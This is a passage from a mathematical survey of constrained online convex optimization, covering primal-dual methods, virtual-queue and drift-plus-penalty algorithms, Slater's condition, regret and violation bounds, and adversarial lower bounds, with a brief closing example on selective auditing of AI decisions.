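**The choice of $\lambda$.** A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ makes the right side $C\sqrt{T}$ and the bracket on the left $K\sqrt{T}$, for some constants $C$ and $K$. The inequality holds for every $\lambda \ge 0$ at once. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives $\text{Regret}_T \le C\sqrt{T}$, which is the first half of the theorem. The value of $\lambda$ that makes the left side largest is $[W]_+/(K\sqrt{T})$, and it gives

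$$\text{Regret}_T + \frac{[W]_+^2}{2K\sqrt{T}} \le C\sqrt{T}.$$

**The crude step.** To get a bound on $W$ from this, one has to know how negative the regret can be. Like Yuan and Lamperski's later proof, this one uses only the bound that regret is at least $-MT$, where $M$ is the most the learner can gain on the comparator in one round. Then

$$[W]_+^2 \le 2K\sqrt{T}\,\big(C\sqrt{T} + MT\big),$$

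which is of order $T^{3/2}$, and $W$ is at most of order $T^{3/4}$.

If regret could never fall below $-C\sqrt{T}$, the same inequality would give a violation of order $\sqrt{T}$. The machine's regret against speed 0.5 is exactly $-W$, because it can beat that comparator only by exceeding the limit. Substituting this into the inequality gives $[W]_+^2 \le 2K\sqrt{T}\,(C\sqrt{T} + W)$, so $W$ is still at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. The general bound of $T^{3/4}$ is looser than necessary for this problem.

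The same replacement doesn't work in general, because a learner can also beat a fixed comparator without violating the constraint. Suppose the loss is $-x$ in the first half of the game and $x$ in the second. Every fixed speed has a total loss of zero. A machine that runs at 0.5 in the first half and then stops has a total loss of $-T/4$ and never exceeds the limit. Regret can therefore be strongly negative without any violation, and the proof has to allow for that.

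Mahdavi and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with less violation than $T^{3/4}$. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with $O(\sqrt{T})$ Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, showed that a queue-based update does this.

### What the regularizer costs

The regularizer reduces the multiplier in every round, so keeping it steady requires some continued violation. The machine's speed settles only when the multiplier is 1 and the two terms of the multiplier's update cancel, which means $x - 0.5 = \theta$. With $T = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0.04$, the speed settles at 0.54. Exceeding the limit by 0.04 in every round would add up to a total violation of 400, or $4\sqrt{T}$.

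Yu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their more elaborate regularizer. It stabilizes the dual variable, but whatever it subtracts from that variable adds to the constraint violation.

The machine also settles very slowly. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ and $\theta = 4\eta$, each round multiplies its swings around the resting speed by about $1 - 1.5/T$, so after $T$ rounds they are still roughly a fifth of their original size, however large $T$ is. The machine is therefore still crossing the limit at the end, and its clipped sum grows in proportion to $T$ while its signed sum is only of order $\sqrt{T}$. Theorem 4 does not rule this out because it covers only the signed sum. So the swings that Yuan and Lamperski saw in their experiments are not specific to their test problem.

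### Zero signed violation by tightening

If the learner can tolerate more regret, it can remove the signed violation entirely. Mahdavi and colleagues do this by replacing $g$ with $g + \gamma$ for a small margin $\gamma > 0$ and running the same algorithm. The learner now aims for $g(x) \le -\gamma$. The earlier bound applies to the tightened constraint, so for some constant $b$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g(x_t) + \gamma\big) \le b\,T^{3/4}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t) \le b\,T^{3/4} - \gamma T .$$

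With $\gamma = b\,T^{-1/4}$ the right side is zero.

With the margin, the algorithm competes with the best decision inside the smaller set, and that decision may lose more than the original comparator. Mahdavi and colleagues show that the difference is at most $(G/\sigma)\,\gamma T$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest slope of $g$ on the boundary of the smaller set. This bound is of order $T^{3/4}$, which dominates the earlier $\sqrt{T}$ regret. For the machine, a margin of 0.1 moves the target speed from 0.5 to 0.4 and adds 0.1 to the loss per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. If the horizon is sixteen times as long, the margin halves and the total added loss is eight times as large.

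Tightening requires some decision to satisfy the constraint with room to spare, since otherwise the smaller set is empty. It also requires that $g$ not be too flat at the new boundary. If $g$ is nearly flat there, a small change in its value can correspond to a large change in the decision, and so to a large loss.

Single rounds can still break the original constraint. The tightened machine's dual variable also starts at zero, so the machine climbs past 0.4 and 0.5 to full speed before the dual variable is large enough to slow it. The margin ensures only that later slack offsets these early violations by the end of the horizon.

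### Choosing the balance between regret and violation

Mahdavi and colleagues proposed a second method, mirror prox, for problems whose constraints are all linear. It first takes a trial step, using the constraint and the current multiplier, and plays the resulting decision. It then computes the gradients at that decision and uses them to take a step from its original starting point. This method bounds both regret and signed violation at order $T^{2/3}$, but the theorem requires at least $164(m+1)^3$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of constraints. For the 96 inequalities that define 8-by-8 doubly stochastic matrices, that is about 150 million rounds.

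Jenatton and colleagues matched this rate for all convex constraints by modestly changing the original algorithm. They gave the decision and the dual variable separate step sizes, and let these and the regularizer vary from round to round so that the learner doesn't need to know $T$. The regularizer in round $t$ is proportional to $t^{-\beta}$, where the user picks $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Regret is then of order $T^{\max(\beta,\,1-\beta)}$ and the signed sum is of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$.

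The violation exponent comes from the same proof as before, with the sum of the regularizers, which is of order $T^{1-\beta}$, in place of $K\sqrt{T}$. Regret can still be as low as $-MT$, so the square of the violation is at most of order $T^{1-\beta} \cdot T$, and the violation is at most of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$. Setting $\beta = 1/2$ gives the rates of Theorem 4, and setting $\beta = 2/3$ makes the regret and violation exponents both $2/3$. Values of $\beta$ below $1/2$ make both bounds worse.

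The trade-off also reduces the regret from tightening the constraints. The margin only has to offset a violation of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$, so it can be of order $T^{-\beta/2}$. At $\beta = 2/3$, this gives zero signed violation with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, down from $T^{3/4}$.

When Jenatton and colleagues tested the methods, the ranking did not follow the exponents in their bounds. On two classification datasets, with about 50,000 and 580,000 examples, their method at $\beta = 2/3$ had lower regret than the original method, which has the better regret bound, of order $\sqrt{T}$. The original theory's step sizes were 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the original method's decisions never got near the boundary, where the best decision lay. On the doubly stochastic matrices, they ran 1,000 rounds, far fewer than the mirror prox theorem requires, and mirror prox reduced its regret more slowly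 than their method.

### From $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{1/4}$

Yuan and Lamperski then proved that Jenatton and colleagues' violation rate also holds for the clipped sum. In 2021, Yi and colleagues reduced the clipped sum to order $T^{1/4}$ for a fixed, known constraint, while keeping regret at order $\sqrt{T}$.

| Method | Regret | Violation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, gradient method | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | signed |
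| Mahdavi and colleagues, tightened | $T^{3/4}$ | 0 | signed |
| Jenatton and colleagues, $\beta = 2/3$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | signed |
| Jenatton and colleagues, tightened | $T^{2/3}$ | 0 | signed |
| Yuan and Lamperski, $\beta = 1/2$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | clipped |
| Yi and colleagues | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/4}$ | clipped |

Their price $q$ adds up clipped violations, so it never falls, and it magnifies each of them by a factor $\rho$:

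$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \rho\,[g(x_t)]_+ .$$

The next decision is the solution of a small optimization problem,

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \Big\{ \alpha\,\langle \nabla f_t(x_t), x\rangle + \alpha\rho\,\hat{q}_t\,[g(x)]_+ + \|x - x_t\|^2 \Big\},$$

where $\hat{q}_t = q_t + \rho\,[g(x_t)]_+$ counts the latest violation twice. The step size $\alpha$ is proportional to $T^{-1/2}$ and the factor $\rho$ to $T^{1/4}$.

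The proof still uses the crude bound that regret is at least $-MT$, which shows that $q_T^2$ is at most of order $T$ and $q_T$ at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. Since $q_T$ is $\rho$ times the clipped sum and $\rho$ is of order $T^{1/4}$, the clipped sum is at most of order $T^{1/4}$.

The methods of Mahdavi and colleagues and of Jenatton and colleagues could not magnify violations in this way. They multiply the dual variable by the slope of $g$ at the current point, so a large dual variable moves the decision far past the boundary. Yi and colleagues adapted Yu and Neely's update, which already magnifies violations by a factor of the same order but uses $g$ without clipping. Yi and colleagues' version uses the clipped function $[g(x)]_+$, which is flat inside the allowed set, so the penalty stops moving the decision once it reaches the boundary, however large the dual variable is.

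The difference is large for the machine. With $T = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\rho = 7$, its speed rises from zero by 0.005 per round and reaches the limit in round 101. It exceeds the limit in the next six rounds, never by more than 0.008, and then stays at exactly 0.5 for the remaining rounds. The clipped sum is about 0.03.

Yi et al. also tested the method on random linear losses with three linear constraints, averaging over 1,000 runs of 5,000 rounds. Its clipped sum was slightly smaller than that of Yu and Neely's method and much smaller than those of the methods by Mahdavi et al. and Jenatton et al. Yi et al. also proved that both regret and the clipped sum are of order $\log T$ when the losses are strongly convex.

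The update takes more computation per round than those of Mahdavi and Jenatton and their colleagues, which need only the value and slope of the constraint function at one point. As in Yu and Neely's method, the learner has to solve a problem that contains the function itself. This is easy for the machine and for a few linear constraints, but for a complicated set it can be about as hard as projection. Once the multiplier is large enough, the solution is the projection of an ordinary gradient step onto the allowed set, which is the computation that Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to avoid. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) lists several later methods that make a similar choice and solve a constrained convex problem in every round.

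## How do virtual queues control violation?

The multiplier in the primal-dual method needs a regularizer to keep it stable, but the regularizer adds violation. Research on communication networks offers another way to set the multiplier. Packets queue at a router when more arrive than it can send. An engineer can treat a constraint on an average as a similar queue, which grows with violation and shrinks with slack. *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* (2009), on wireless scheduling, calls this a virtual queue. Keeping the queue from growing too fast is enough to meet the average constraint.

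The queue starts empty, at $Q_1 = 0$, and after each round it becomes

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\big(Q_t + g_t(x_t),\; 0\big).$$

This is the same counter as in Sinha and Vaze's interval measure, but here the learner also uses it to choose decisions. Four rounds show how it behaves:

| Round | $g_t(x_t)$ | Queue afterwards | Signed sum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
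| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The queue ends 0.5 above the signed sum, because it was already empty in round 1 and could not store that round's slack. In general it can never end below the signed sum. Since $\max(z, 0) \ge z$, each update gives $Q_{t+1} - Q_t \ge g_t(x_t)$, and adding up all rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t) \le Q_{T+1}.$$

A learner that keeps its queue at order $\sqrt{T}$ therefore has signed violation of at most order $\sqrt{T}$. This bound does not apply to the clipped sum, which is 0.6 in the table even though the queue ends at 0.4.

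### Drift plus penalty

To keep the queue short, network engineers track $L_t = Q_t^2/2$ and its change from one round to the next, the drift $\Delta_t = L_{t+1} - L_t$. Squaring makes an increase count for more when the queue is already long. Since $\max(z,0)^2 \le z^2$,

$$\Delta_t \le Q_t\, g_t(x_t) + \tfrac12\, g_t(x_t)^2 \le Q_t\, g_t(x_t) + \tfrac12 F^2 ,$$

where $F$ again bounds the size of the constraint function. Minimizing this bound alone would drain the queue as fast as possible, at any cost. The drift-plus-penalty rule therefore adds the loss, multiplied by a weight $V$, and minimizes

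$$V f_t(x) + Q_t\, g_t(x)$$

in every round.

*Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs* (2014) applies the rule to a transmitter with a queue of real data. In each time slot, the transmitter observes the channel rate $\omega$, the amount of data the channel can carry, and either uses one unit of power to send or waits. It sends when $Q\omega \ge V$, where $Q$ is the backlog. With $V = 100$, it waits for a rate of at least 5 when the backlog is 20, but only at least 1 when the backlog is 100. A larger $V$ makes it wait for better conditions, which saves power but lengthens the queue. In general, average power stays within order $1/V$ of the minimum, and the average queue is of order $V$.

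Dividing the rule by $V$ gives $f_t(x) + (Q_t/V)\, g_t(x)$. This is the Lagrangian from the primal-dual method, with $Q_t/V$ as the dual variable.

### The rule when the functions arrive late

The transmitter sees the channel before it acts, but the learner in constrained online optimization does not see $f_t$ and $g_t$ until afterwards. Neely and Yu (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints*, and Yu, Neely and Wei in the same year, use the tangents of the latest functions instead, and add a charge for moving far:

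$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Big\{ V\langle \nabla f_t(x_t), x\rangle + Q_t \langle \nabla g_t(x_t), x\rangle + \alpha \|x - x_t\|^2 \Big\}.$$

The solution is a projected gradient step on $f_t + (Q_t/V)\,g_t$ with step size $V/(2\alpha)$, so it takes no more computation than the step of Mahdavi and colleagues. The queue then adds an estimate of the constraint value at the *new* decision:

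$$Q_{t+1} = \max\big(Q_t + g_t(x_t) + \langle \nabla g_t(x_t),\, x_{t+1} - x_t\rangle,\; 0\big).$$

With this change, the drift depends on $x_{t+1}$, which the learner is about to choose, so the minimization can limit the drift. However, the bound on the signed sum gains a movement term and becomes $Q_{T+1} + G\sum_t \|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$.

The distance argument for gradient descent now gives, for every fixed decision $u$,

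$$\Delta_t + V\big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u)\big) \le Q_t\, g_t(u) + \alpha\big(\|u-x_t\|^2 - \|u-x_{t+1}\|^2\big) + \frac{V^2G^2}{4\alpha} + B,$$

with $B = (F+GD)^2/2$ for a single constraint. Setting $u$ to the comparator bounds the regret, and setting it to a decision with slack bounds the queue.

If the comparator satisfies every round's constraint, $Q_t\, g_t(u)$ is never positive. Summing over all rounds and dividing by $V$ then gives

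$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{\alpha D^2}{V} + \frac{V G^2 T}{4\alpha} + \frac{BT}{V}.$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for gradient descent with step size $V/(2\alpha)$. The third comes from the queue and shrinks as $V$ grows. But with a larger $V$, the queue must be longer to put the same weight $Q_t/V$ on the constraint. The machine slows down only when this weight exceeds 1, so its queue has to grow past $V$. With $V = \sqrt{T}$ and $\alpha = T$, all three regret terms are of order $\sqrt{T}$. Raising $V$ further at the same step size would lengthen the queue without improving the order of the regret.

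### Slater's condition

To limit the queue's growth, the 2017 proofs rely on Slater's condition, which requires some decision $s$ to satisfy the constraint with a margin $\varepsilon > 0$, i.e. $g_t(s) \le -\varepsilon$. For the machine with its limit of 0.5, standing still has a margin of 0.5. Neely and Yu consider the condition natural wherever the learner can choose to allocate no power or resources. Recent work still uses it. For example, *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* requires one decision to satisfy the constraint with the same margin in every round.

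Setting $u = s$ in the inequality above, and using the fact that $f_t(s)$ exceeds $f_t(x_t)$ by at most $GD$, gives

$$\Delta_t \le -\varepsilon\, Q_t + VGD + \frac{V^2G^2}{4\alpha} + B + \alpha\big(\|s-x_t\|^2 - \|s-x_{t+1}\|^2\big).$$

The first term is the negative drift. It reduces the queue more strongly as the queue grows, but when the margin is small, the queue has to be longer before this term outweighs the others.

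With $\alpha = T$, the distance term could be as large as $TD^2$ in one round. But the distances telescope, so their total over a stretch of $\sqrt{T}$ rounds is also at most $TD^2$, an average of $\sqrt{T}D^2$ per round. A queue well above order $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$ must therefore shrink over such a stretch. Since the queue can grow by at most $F + GD$ in any round, it never gets far above that level.

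With $T = 10{,}000$, $V = 100$ and $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the machine's queue climbs to about 171, well below the cap of about 700 from Neely and Yu's formula. The speed then swings between 0 and 1 roughly every 890 rounds. The signed sum stays between about 5 and 145 after the first climb, while the clipped sum reaches about 1,600. Slater's condition keeps the queue bounded but does not prevent these swings.

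The condition fails whenever a constraint cannot be satisfied strictly. Suppose the machine must not run at all, and the constraint function is $g(x) = x^2$. No speed makes $g$ negative, so the queue never shrinks. With multiplier $\lambda$, the machine runs at the speed that minimizes $-x + \lambda x^2$, which is $1/(2\lambda)$, so no finite multiplier stops it completely. With $\lambda = Q/V$, the queue grows by about $V^2/(4Q^2)$ per round. When $V = \sqrt{T}$, it reaches about $0.9\,T^{2/3}$, or roughly 420 after 10,000 rounds, and the signed violation grows at the same rate.

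Slater's condition fails for doubly stochastic matrices, one of the examples that first motivated constraints of this kind. Each row and column of such a matrix must sum to one. Each requirement becomes two inequalities, that the sum is at most one and that it is at least one, and no matrix can satisfy both strictly.

### Constraints that change

Neely and Yu let the constraints vary arbitrarily, as long as one fixed decision satisfies every round's constraints with margin $\varepsilon$. They measure regret against decisions that satisfy the constraints in every round. With $\alpha = V^2$, the average regret and average signed violation are both of order $1/V$ after $V^2$ rounds, so both totals are of order $\sqrt{T}$ when $V = \sqrt{T}$.

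For random constraints, Yu, Neely and Wei need the margin only on average, so $\mathbb{E}[g_t(s)] \le -\varepsilon$. Their comparator likewise has to satisfy the constraint only in expectation. A single $Q_t\,g_t(u)$ can then be positive, but its expected value cannot. The queue at the start of round $t$ depends only on earlier draws, so it is independent of the new constraint, and

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t\, g_t(u)] = \mathbb{E}[Q_t]\;\mathbb{E}[g_t(u)] \le 0 .$$

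When the losses may depend on past draws but not future ones, expected regret and expected signed violation are both of order $\sqrt{T}$. With high probability, their realized totals are at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

Randomness makes the queue harder to bound, because a run of bad draws can lengthen it even when the expected drift is negative. Yu, Neely and Wei prove a lemma that bounds any process that changes by a limited amount per round and falls on average over a fixed window whenever it is above some level. They apply it with a window of $\sqrt{T}$ rounds because, as before, a shorter window would leave too much of the distance term in each round.

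Both violation bounds get worse as the margin $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The queue bound grows like $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for random constraints and like $1/\varepsilon$ for arbitrary ones. In the arbitrary case, Neely and Yu's final violation bound still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ because they bound the movement term loosely.

### Constant violation for a fixed constraint

If the constraint is known and never changes, the signed violation need not grow with $T$ at all. Yu and Neely multiply the constraint by $\gamma = T^{1/4}$ before adding it to the queue:

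$$Q_{t+1} = \max\big(-\gamma g(x_t),\; Q_t + \gamma g(x_t)\big).$$

The signed sum is then at most $Q_{T+1}/\gamma$. The next decision minimizes

$$\langle \nabla f_t(x_t), x\rangle + \big(Q_{t+1} + \gamma g(x_t)\big)\,\gamma g(x) + \alpha\|x-x_t\|^2 ,$$

with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{T}$. The price in the middle term counts the latest constraint value twice. The first entry in the queue's maximum ensures that this price is never negative.

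In the ordinary drift bound, such a large multiplier would ruin the regret. The leftover term $\tfrac12\gamma^2 g(x_t)^2$ could add up to order $T^{3/2}$. Counting the latest value twice replaces this leftover with

$$\tfrac12\gamma^2\big(g(x_{t+1})^2 - g(x_t)^2\big),$$

plus an error that depends on how far the decision moved, which the $\alpha$ term absorbs. The differences telescope, so regret stays at order $\sqrt{T}$. This works because a small move can change a fixed constraint function's value only slightly. If the function itself changed between rounds, its value could jump even when the decision stayed put.

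Under Slater's condition the queue is at most of order $T^{1/4}/\varepsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma$ removes the dependence on $T$. For a single constraint, the proof gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t) \le 2F + \frac{\tfrac12(G^2+1)D^2 + 2F^2 + 2GD}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the machine, this bound is 8 for any horizon. If the limit were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the margin would be 0.05 and the bound about 98. With a limit of 0.005, the bound would be about 1,000, ten times $\sqrt{T}$ for a run of 10,000 rounds. A bound of order 1 is only informative if the margin is large enough relative to the horizon. Without any margin, the crude bound on negative regret still bounds this algorithm's signed violation by order $T^{1/4}$.

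The machine's violation is far below the bound. Over 10,000 rounds, its speed exceeds 0.5 by at most 0.0025, and its clipped sum is only about 0.007. Counting the latest value twice damps the swings in speed because the penalty weight starts to fall as soon as the speed does. In Yu and Neely's own test, with random linear losses over 5,000 rounds, the method had less signed violation than the methods of Mahdavi and colleagues and of Jenatton and colleagues.

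The algorithm requires $T$ as an input but not $\varepsilon$. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can restart the algorithm with planned horizons of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each restart adds at most a constant to the violation, so the total violation is of order $\log T$, and regret remains of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### Doing without Slater's condition

Slater's condition guarantees that some finite weight on constraint violation, called a Lagrange multiplier, makes the constrained optimum minimize the sum of the loss and the weighted violation. For the machine with limit 0.5 this multiplier is 1, and for the constraint $x^2 \le 0$ there is none. Some results assume only that a multiplier exists. Under this assumption, *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (2014) shows that drift-plus-penalty comes within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after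 a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. That result covers random or unchanging problems, but not adversarial losses. In 2020, Wei and colleagues relaxed Slater's condition in a similar way for random constraints with arbitrary losses, with a violation bound that depends on the size of the multipliers.

In June 2026, Yu, Lee and Lee removed both assumptions for random constraints. Their learner takes a gradient step on $f_t + \lambda_t g_t$, where the price is an exponential function of the queue, and then subtracts a regularizer $R_t$ from the queue:

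$$\lambda_t = \gamma_t e^{\gamma_t Q_t}, \qquad Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t .$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is about $1/(12F\sqrt{t})$ once $t$ is large. The queue may become negative, but the price is always positive. The regularizer is

$$R_t = 12\gamma_t F^2 + 4DG\,\frac{\sqrt{S_t} - \sqrt{S_{t-1}}}{\lambda_t}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \lambda_\tau^2 .$$

Expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and expected signed violation is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, and neither depends on a margin. The learner does not need to know $T$ in advance.

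| Method | Constraints | Margin required | Regret | Signed violation | Growth of the violation bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and Yu | arbitrary | in every round | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Yu, Neely and Wei | random | on average | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Yu and Neely | fixed | yes | $\sqrt{T}$ | constant | $1/\varepsilon$ |
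| Yu, Lee and Lee | random | none | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ | none |

The reason for this regularizer appears when one adds the drift of the exponential function to the regret. Leaving out smaller terms, and writing $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{T+1}$,

$$\text{Regret}_T + e^{\gamma Q_{T+1}} \le 2DG\sqrt{T} + 2DG\sqrt{S_T} - \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t R_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\, g_t(u).$$

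The $\sqrt{S_T}$ term is the regret from the large steps that large multipliers cause. The 2017 proofs use Slater's condition to keep the multipliers small. Here the regularizer cancels the term however large they are. Multiplying $R_t$ by $\lambda_t$ removes the fraction, so the square roots telescope when summed, and half of that sum is at least $2DG\sqrt{S_T}$. The last sum is at most zero in expectation because each multiplier depends only on earlier draws.

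This leaves an upper bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on the sum of expected regret and the exponential. Regret can still be as low as $-GDT$, so the exponential may be of order $T$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\gamma$ shows that the expected queue is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The crude bound on negative regret increased the violation bound of Mahdavi and colleagues by a factor of $T^{1/4}$, but here it adds only a logarithmic factor. Yu, Lee and Lee took the exponential from Sinha and Vaze, who use it for clipped violation.

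The regularizer still adds violation, since the signed sum equals $Q_{T+1} + \sum_t R_t$. When the multiplier is steady, $R_t$ is about $(F + 2DG)/\sqrt{t}$ whatever the multiplier's size, whereas the regularizer of Mahdavi and colleagues grows in proportion to the multiplier. Even when the multiplier varies, the expected value of $\sum_t R_t$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

For the machine that must not run at all, the new bound of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ improves on the $T^{2/3}$ bound of drift-plus-penalty, but its constants are large. For the ordinary machine with limit 0.5, the new bound drops below the largest violation physically possible, $0.5\,T$, only after about 40,000 rounds. Yu, Neely and Wei's bound takes about 400,000 rounds, even though it has no logarithm in $T$.

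A larger regularizer gives similar bounds on realized regret and violation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ and signed violation is of order $\sqrt{T}\log(T/\delta) + \log^{3/2}(T/\delta)$. The extra regularization offsets random fluctuations in $\sum_t \lambda_t\, g_t(u)$. For strongly convex losses, expected regret falls to order $\log T$, but the violation bound stays at order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

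All these bounds for random constraints depend on the new constraint being independent of the current multiplier $\lambda_t$. An adversary who sees $\lambda_t$ could make $g_t(u)$ positive when $\lambda_t$ is large and negative when it is small. The comparator $u$ would satisfy the constraint on average, but $\sum_t \lambda_t\, g_t(u)$ could still be large.

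## What can be promised when an adversary chooses the constraints?

The proofs for random constraints fail against an adversary. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that, in this setting, no algorithm can compete with every decision that satisfies the constraint on average.

### A game with no good strategy

The proof uses a small game with rewards instead of losses. In each round, the learner picks a row and the opponent picks a column at the same time.

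| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Row 2 | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The learner aims for a high average reward, but its long-run average penalty must not exceed zero. Row 1 always earns more than row 2. Row 1 breaks the constraint only when the opponent plays column 2.

The learner may randomize, so its decision is a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the probability of playing row 1. Because expected rewards and penalties are linear in $\alpha$, this is a simple case of constrained online convex optimization.

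Let $q$ be the share of rounds in which the opponent plays column 2. A fixed $\alpha$ then has average reward and penalty

$$r = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\,q, \qquad c = 2\alpha q - 1.$$

Both increase with $\alpha$, so the best fixed choice in hindsight is the largest $\alpha$ that keeps $c$ at or below zero. For $q \le 1/2$ this is $\alpha = 1$, and for larger $q$ it is $\alpha = 1/(2q)$. The best reward in hindsight is therefore

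$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \le \tfrac12, \\[2pt] \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2q} - q & \text{if } q > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

It falls to 0 when the opponent always plays column 2.

The opponent can keep the learner below $r^*$ by repeating two phases:

1. Play column 2 until row 1 makes up at most 3/4 of all the learner's choices so far.
2. Play column 1 for as many rounds as phase 1 lasted.

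If the learner respects the constraint, phase 1 has to end, because otherwise $q$ would approach 1 and the learner would have to reduce its share of row 1 to 1/2. At the end of each phase 2, the opponent has played both columns equally often, so $q = 1/2$ and the best reward in hindsight is 1.

Suppose phase 1 ends after round $s$ and phase 2 after round $t$. The learner has played row 1 at most $\tfrac34 s$ times by round $s$ and at most $t - s$ times after that, for a total of at most $t - s/4$. Phase 2 lasts at most $s$ rounds, so $s \ge t/2$ and the total is at most $\tfrac78 t$. Only row 1 earns a positive reward, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8. Its regret is at least $t/8$ at the end of every cycle.

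The constraint in this game is signed, and clipping it would only make the learner's task harder.

### Why the comparator is too strong

Suppose the opponent plays column 2 for 100 rounds and then column 1 for 100 rounds. The best fixed choice in hindsight is row 1. Its total penalty is 100 at the halfway point and returns to zero by the end.

The learner cannot safely copy the comparator, because after 100 rounds it does not know whether the opponent will switch to column 1. If it keeps playing row 1 and the opponent stays with column 2, its average penalty stays at 1. If it plays row 2 in part of the first half and the opponent then switches, it has given up reward that it cannot recover. The comparator can violate the constraint early and offset the violation later because it is picked after the last round, when the opponent's moves are all known.

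*Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same obstacle in a forecasting problem. In each round a forecaster states a probability from 0 to 1/2, and its average forecast should match the share of rounds in which some event occurs. A coin toss decides in advance whether the event never occurs or occurs in every round of the second half. A constant forecast of 0 would be right in the first case, and a constant forecast of 1/2 in the second. But a forecaster that states 0 throughout the first half can raise its overall average to only 1/4 if the event then begins. Zhang and colleagues prove that every forecaster misses by at least 1/8 on average over the coin toss.

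The obstacle depends on the opponent's influence over the penalties. Mannor and colleagues show that the best reward in hindsight is attainable if only the learner's action affects the penalties, as with a fixed constraint. The set of allowed choices is then the same for every $q$, so $r^*$ is a maximum of linear functions of $q$ and hence convex. In the game above, $r^*$ is flat up to $q = 1/2$ and then drops steeply, so it is not convex.

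### What the learner can still attain

The learner can attain the closed convex hull of $r^*$, the largest continuous convex function that never exceeds $r^*$, as long as some mix of the learner's actions satisfies the constraint for every mix of the opponent's actions. For the game above, the hull is the straight line $1 - q$. When the opponent plays both columns equally often, the learner can guarantee an average reward of 1/2, while the best average reward in hindsight is 1.

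One strategy that achieves this uses calibrated forecasts of the opponent's play. Calibration means that in the rounds where the forecast is $q_i$, the opponent's actual frequencies are close to $q_i$. The learner plays the best allowed response to each forecast, so it meets the constraint within each group of rounds and earns about $r^*(q_i)$ there. If $w_i$ is the share of rounds with forecast $q_i$, its average reward is about

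$$\sum_i w_i\, r^*(q_i),$$

which is at least the value of the hull at the overall frequency $q$. The difficulty was computational, as Mannor and colleagues knew of no efficient way to produce calibrated forecasts and used heuristics in their experiments.

With a single constraint, no higher continuous function is attainable. In the game, the opponent can play a long stretch of column 2 followed by an equally long stretch of column 1. The constraint must also hold at the switch, up to a vanishing error, so the learner averages at most about 0 in the first stretch and 1 in the second. Knowing this schedule in advance would not help the learner. In more complicated games, the opponent starts with the stretches in which a little extra penalty would add the most reward. This ordering works only with one constraint, and Mannor and colleagues did not prove that the hull is the limit when there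 are several.

The restriction to continuous functions can make the limit needlessly low, as Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, point out. In their problem, an AI system attaches a confidence score to each of its decisions, and an auditor checks some of them. The learner wants to leave as many decisions unchecked as possible while missing at most a share $\alpha$ of the errors. The closed convex hull is just $\alpha$, which the learner can reach by ignoring the scores and checking at random. Without the requirement of continuity, the limit is

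$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the share of decisions that score higher than every error. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.4$, the learner can leave 46% of decisions unchecked instead of 10%. Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that attains this limit as long as errors make up a steady share of the decisions.

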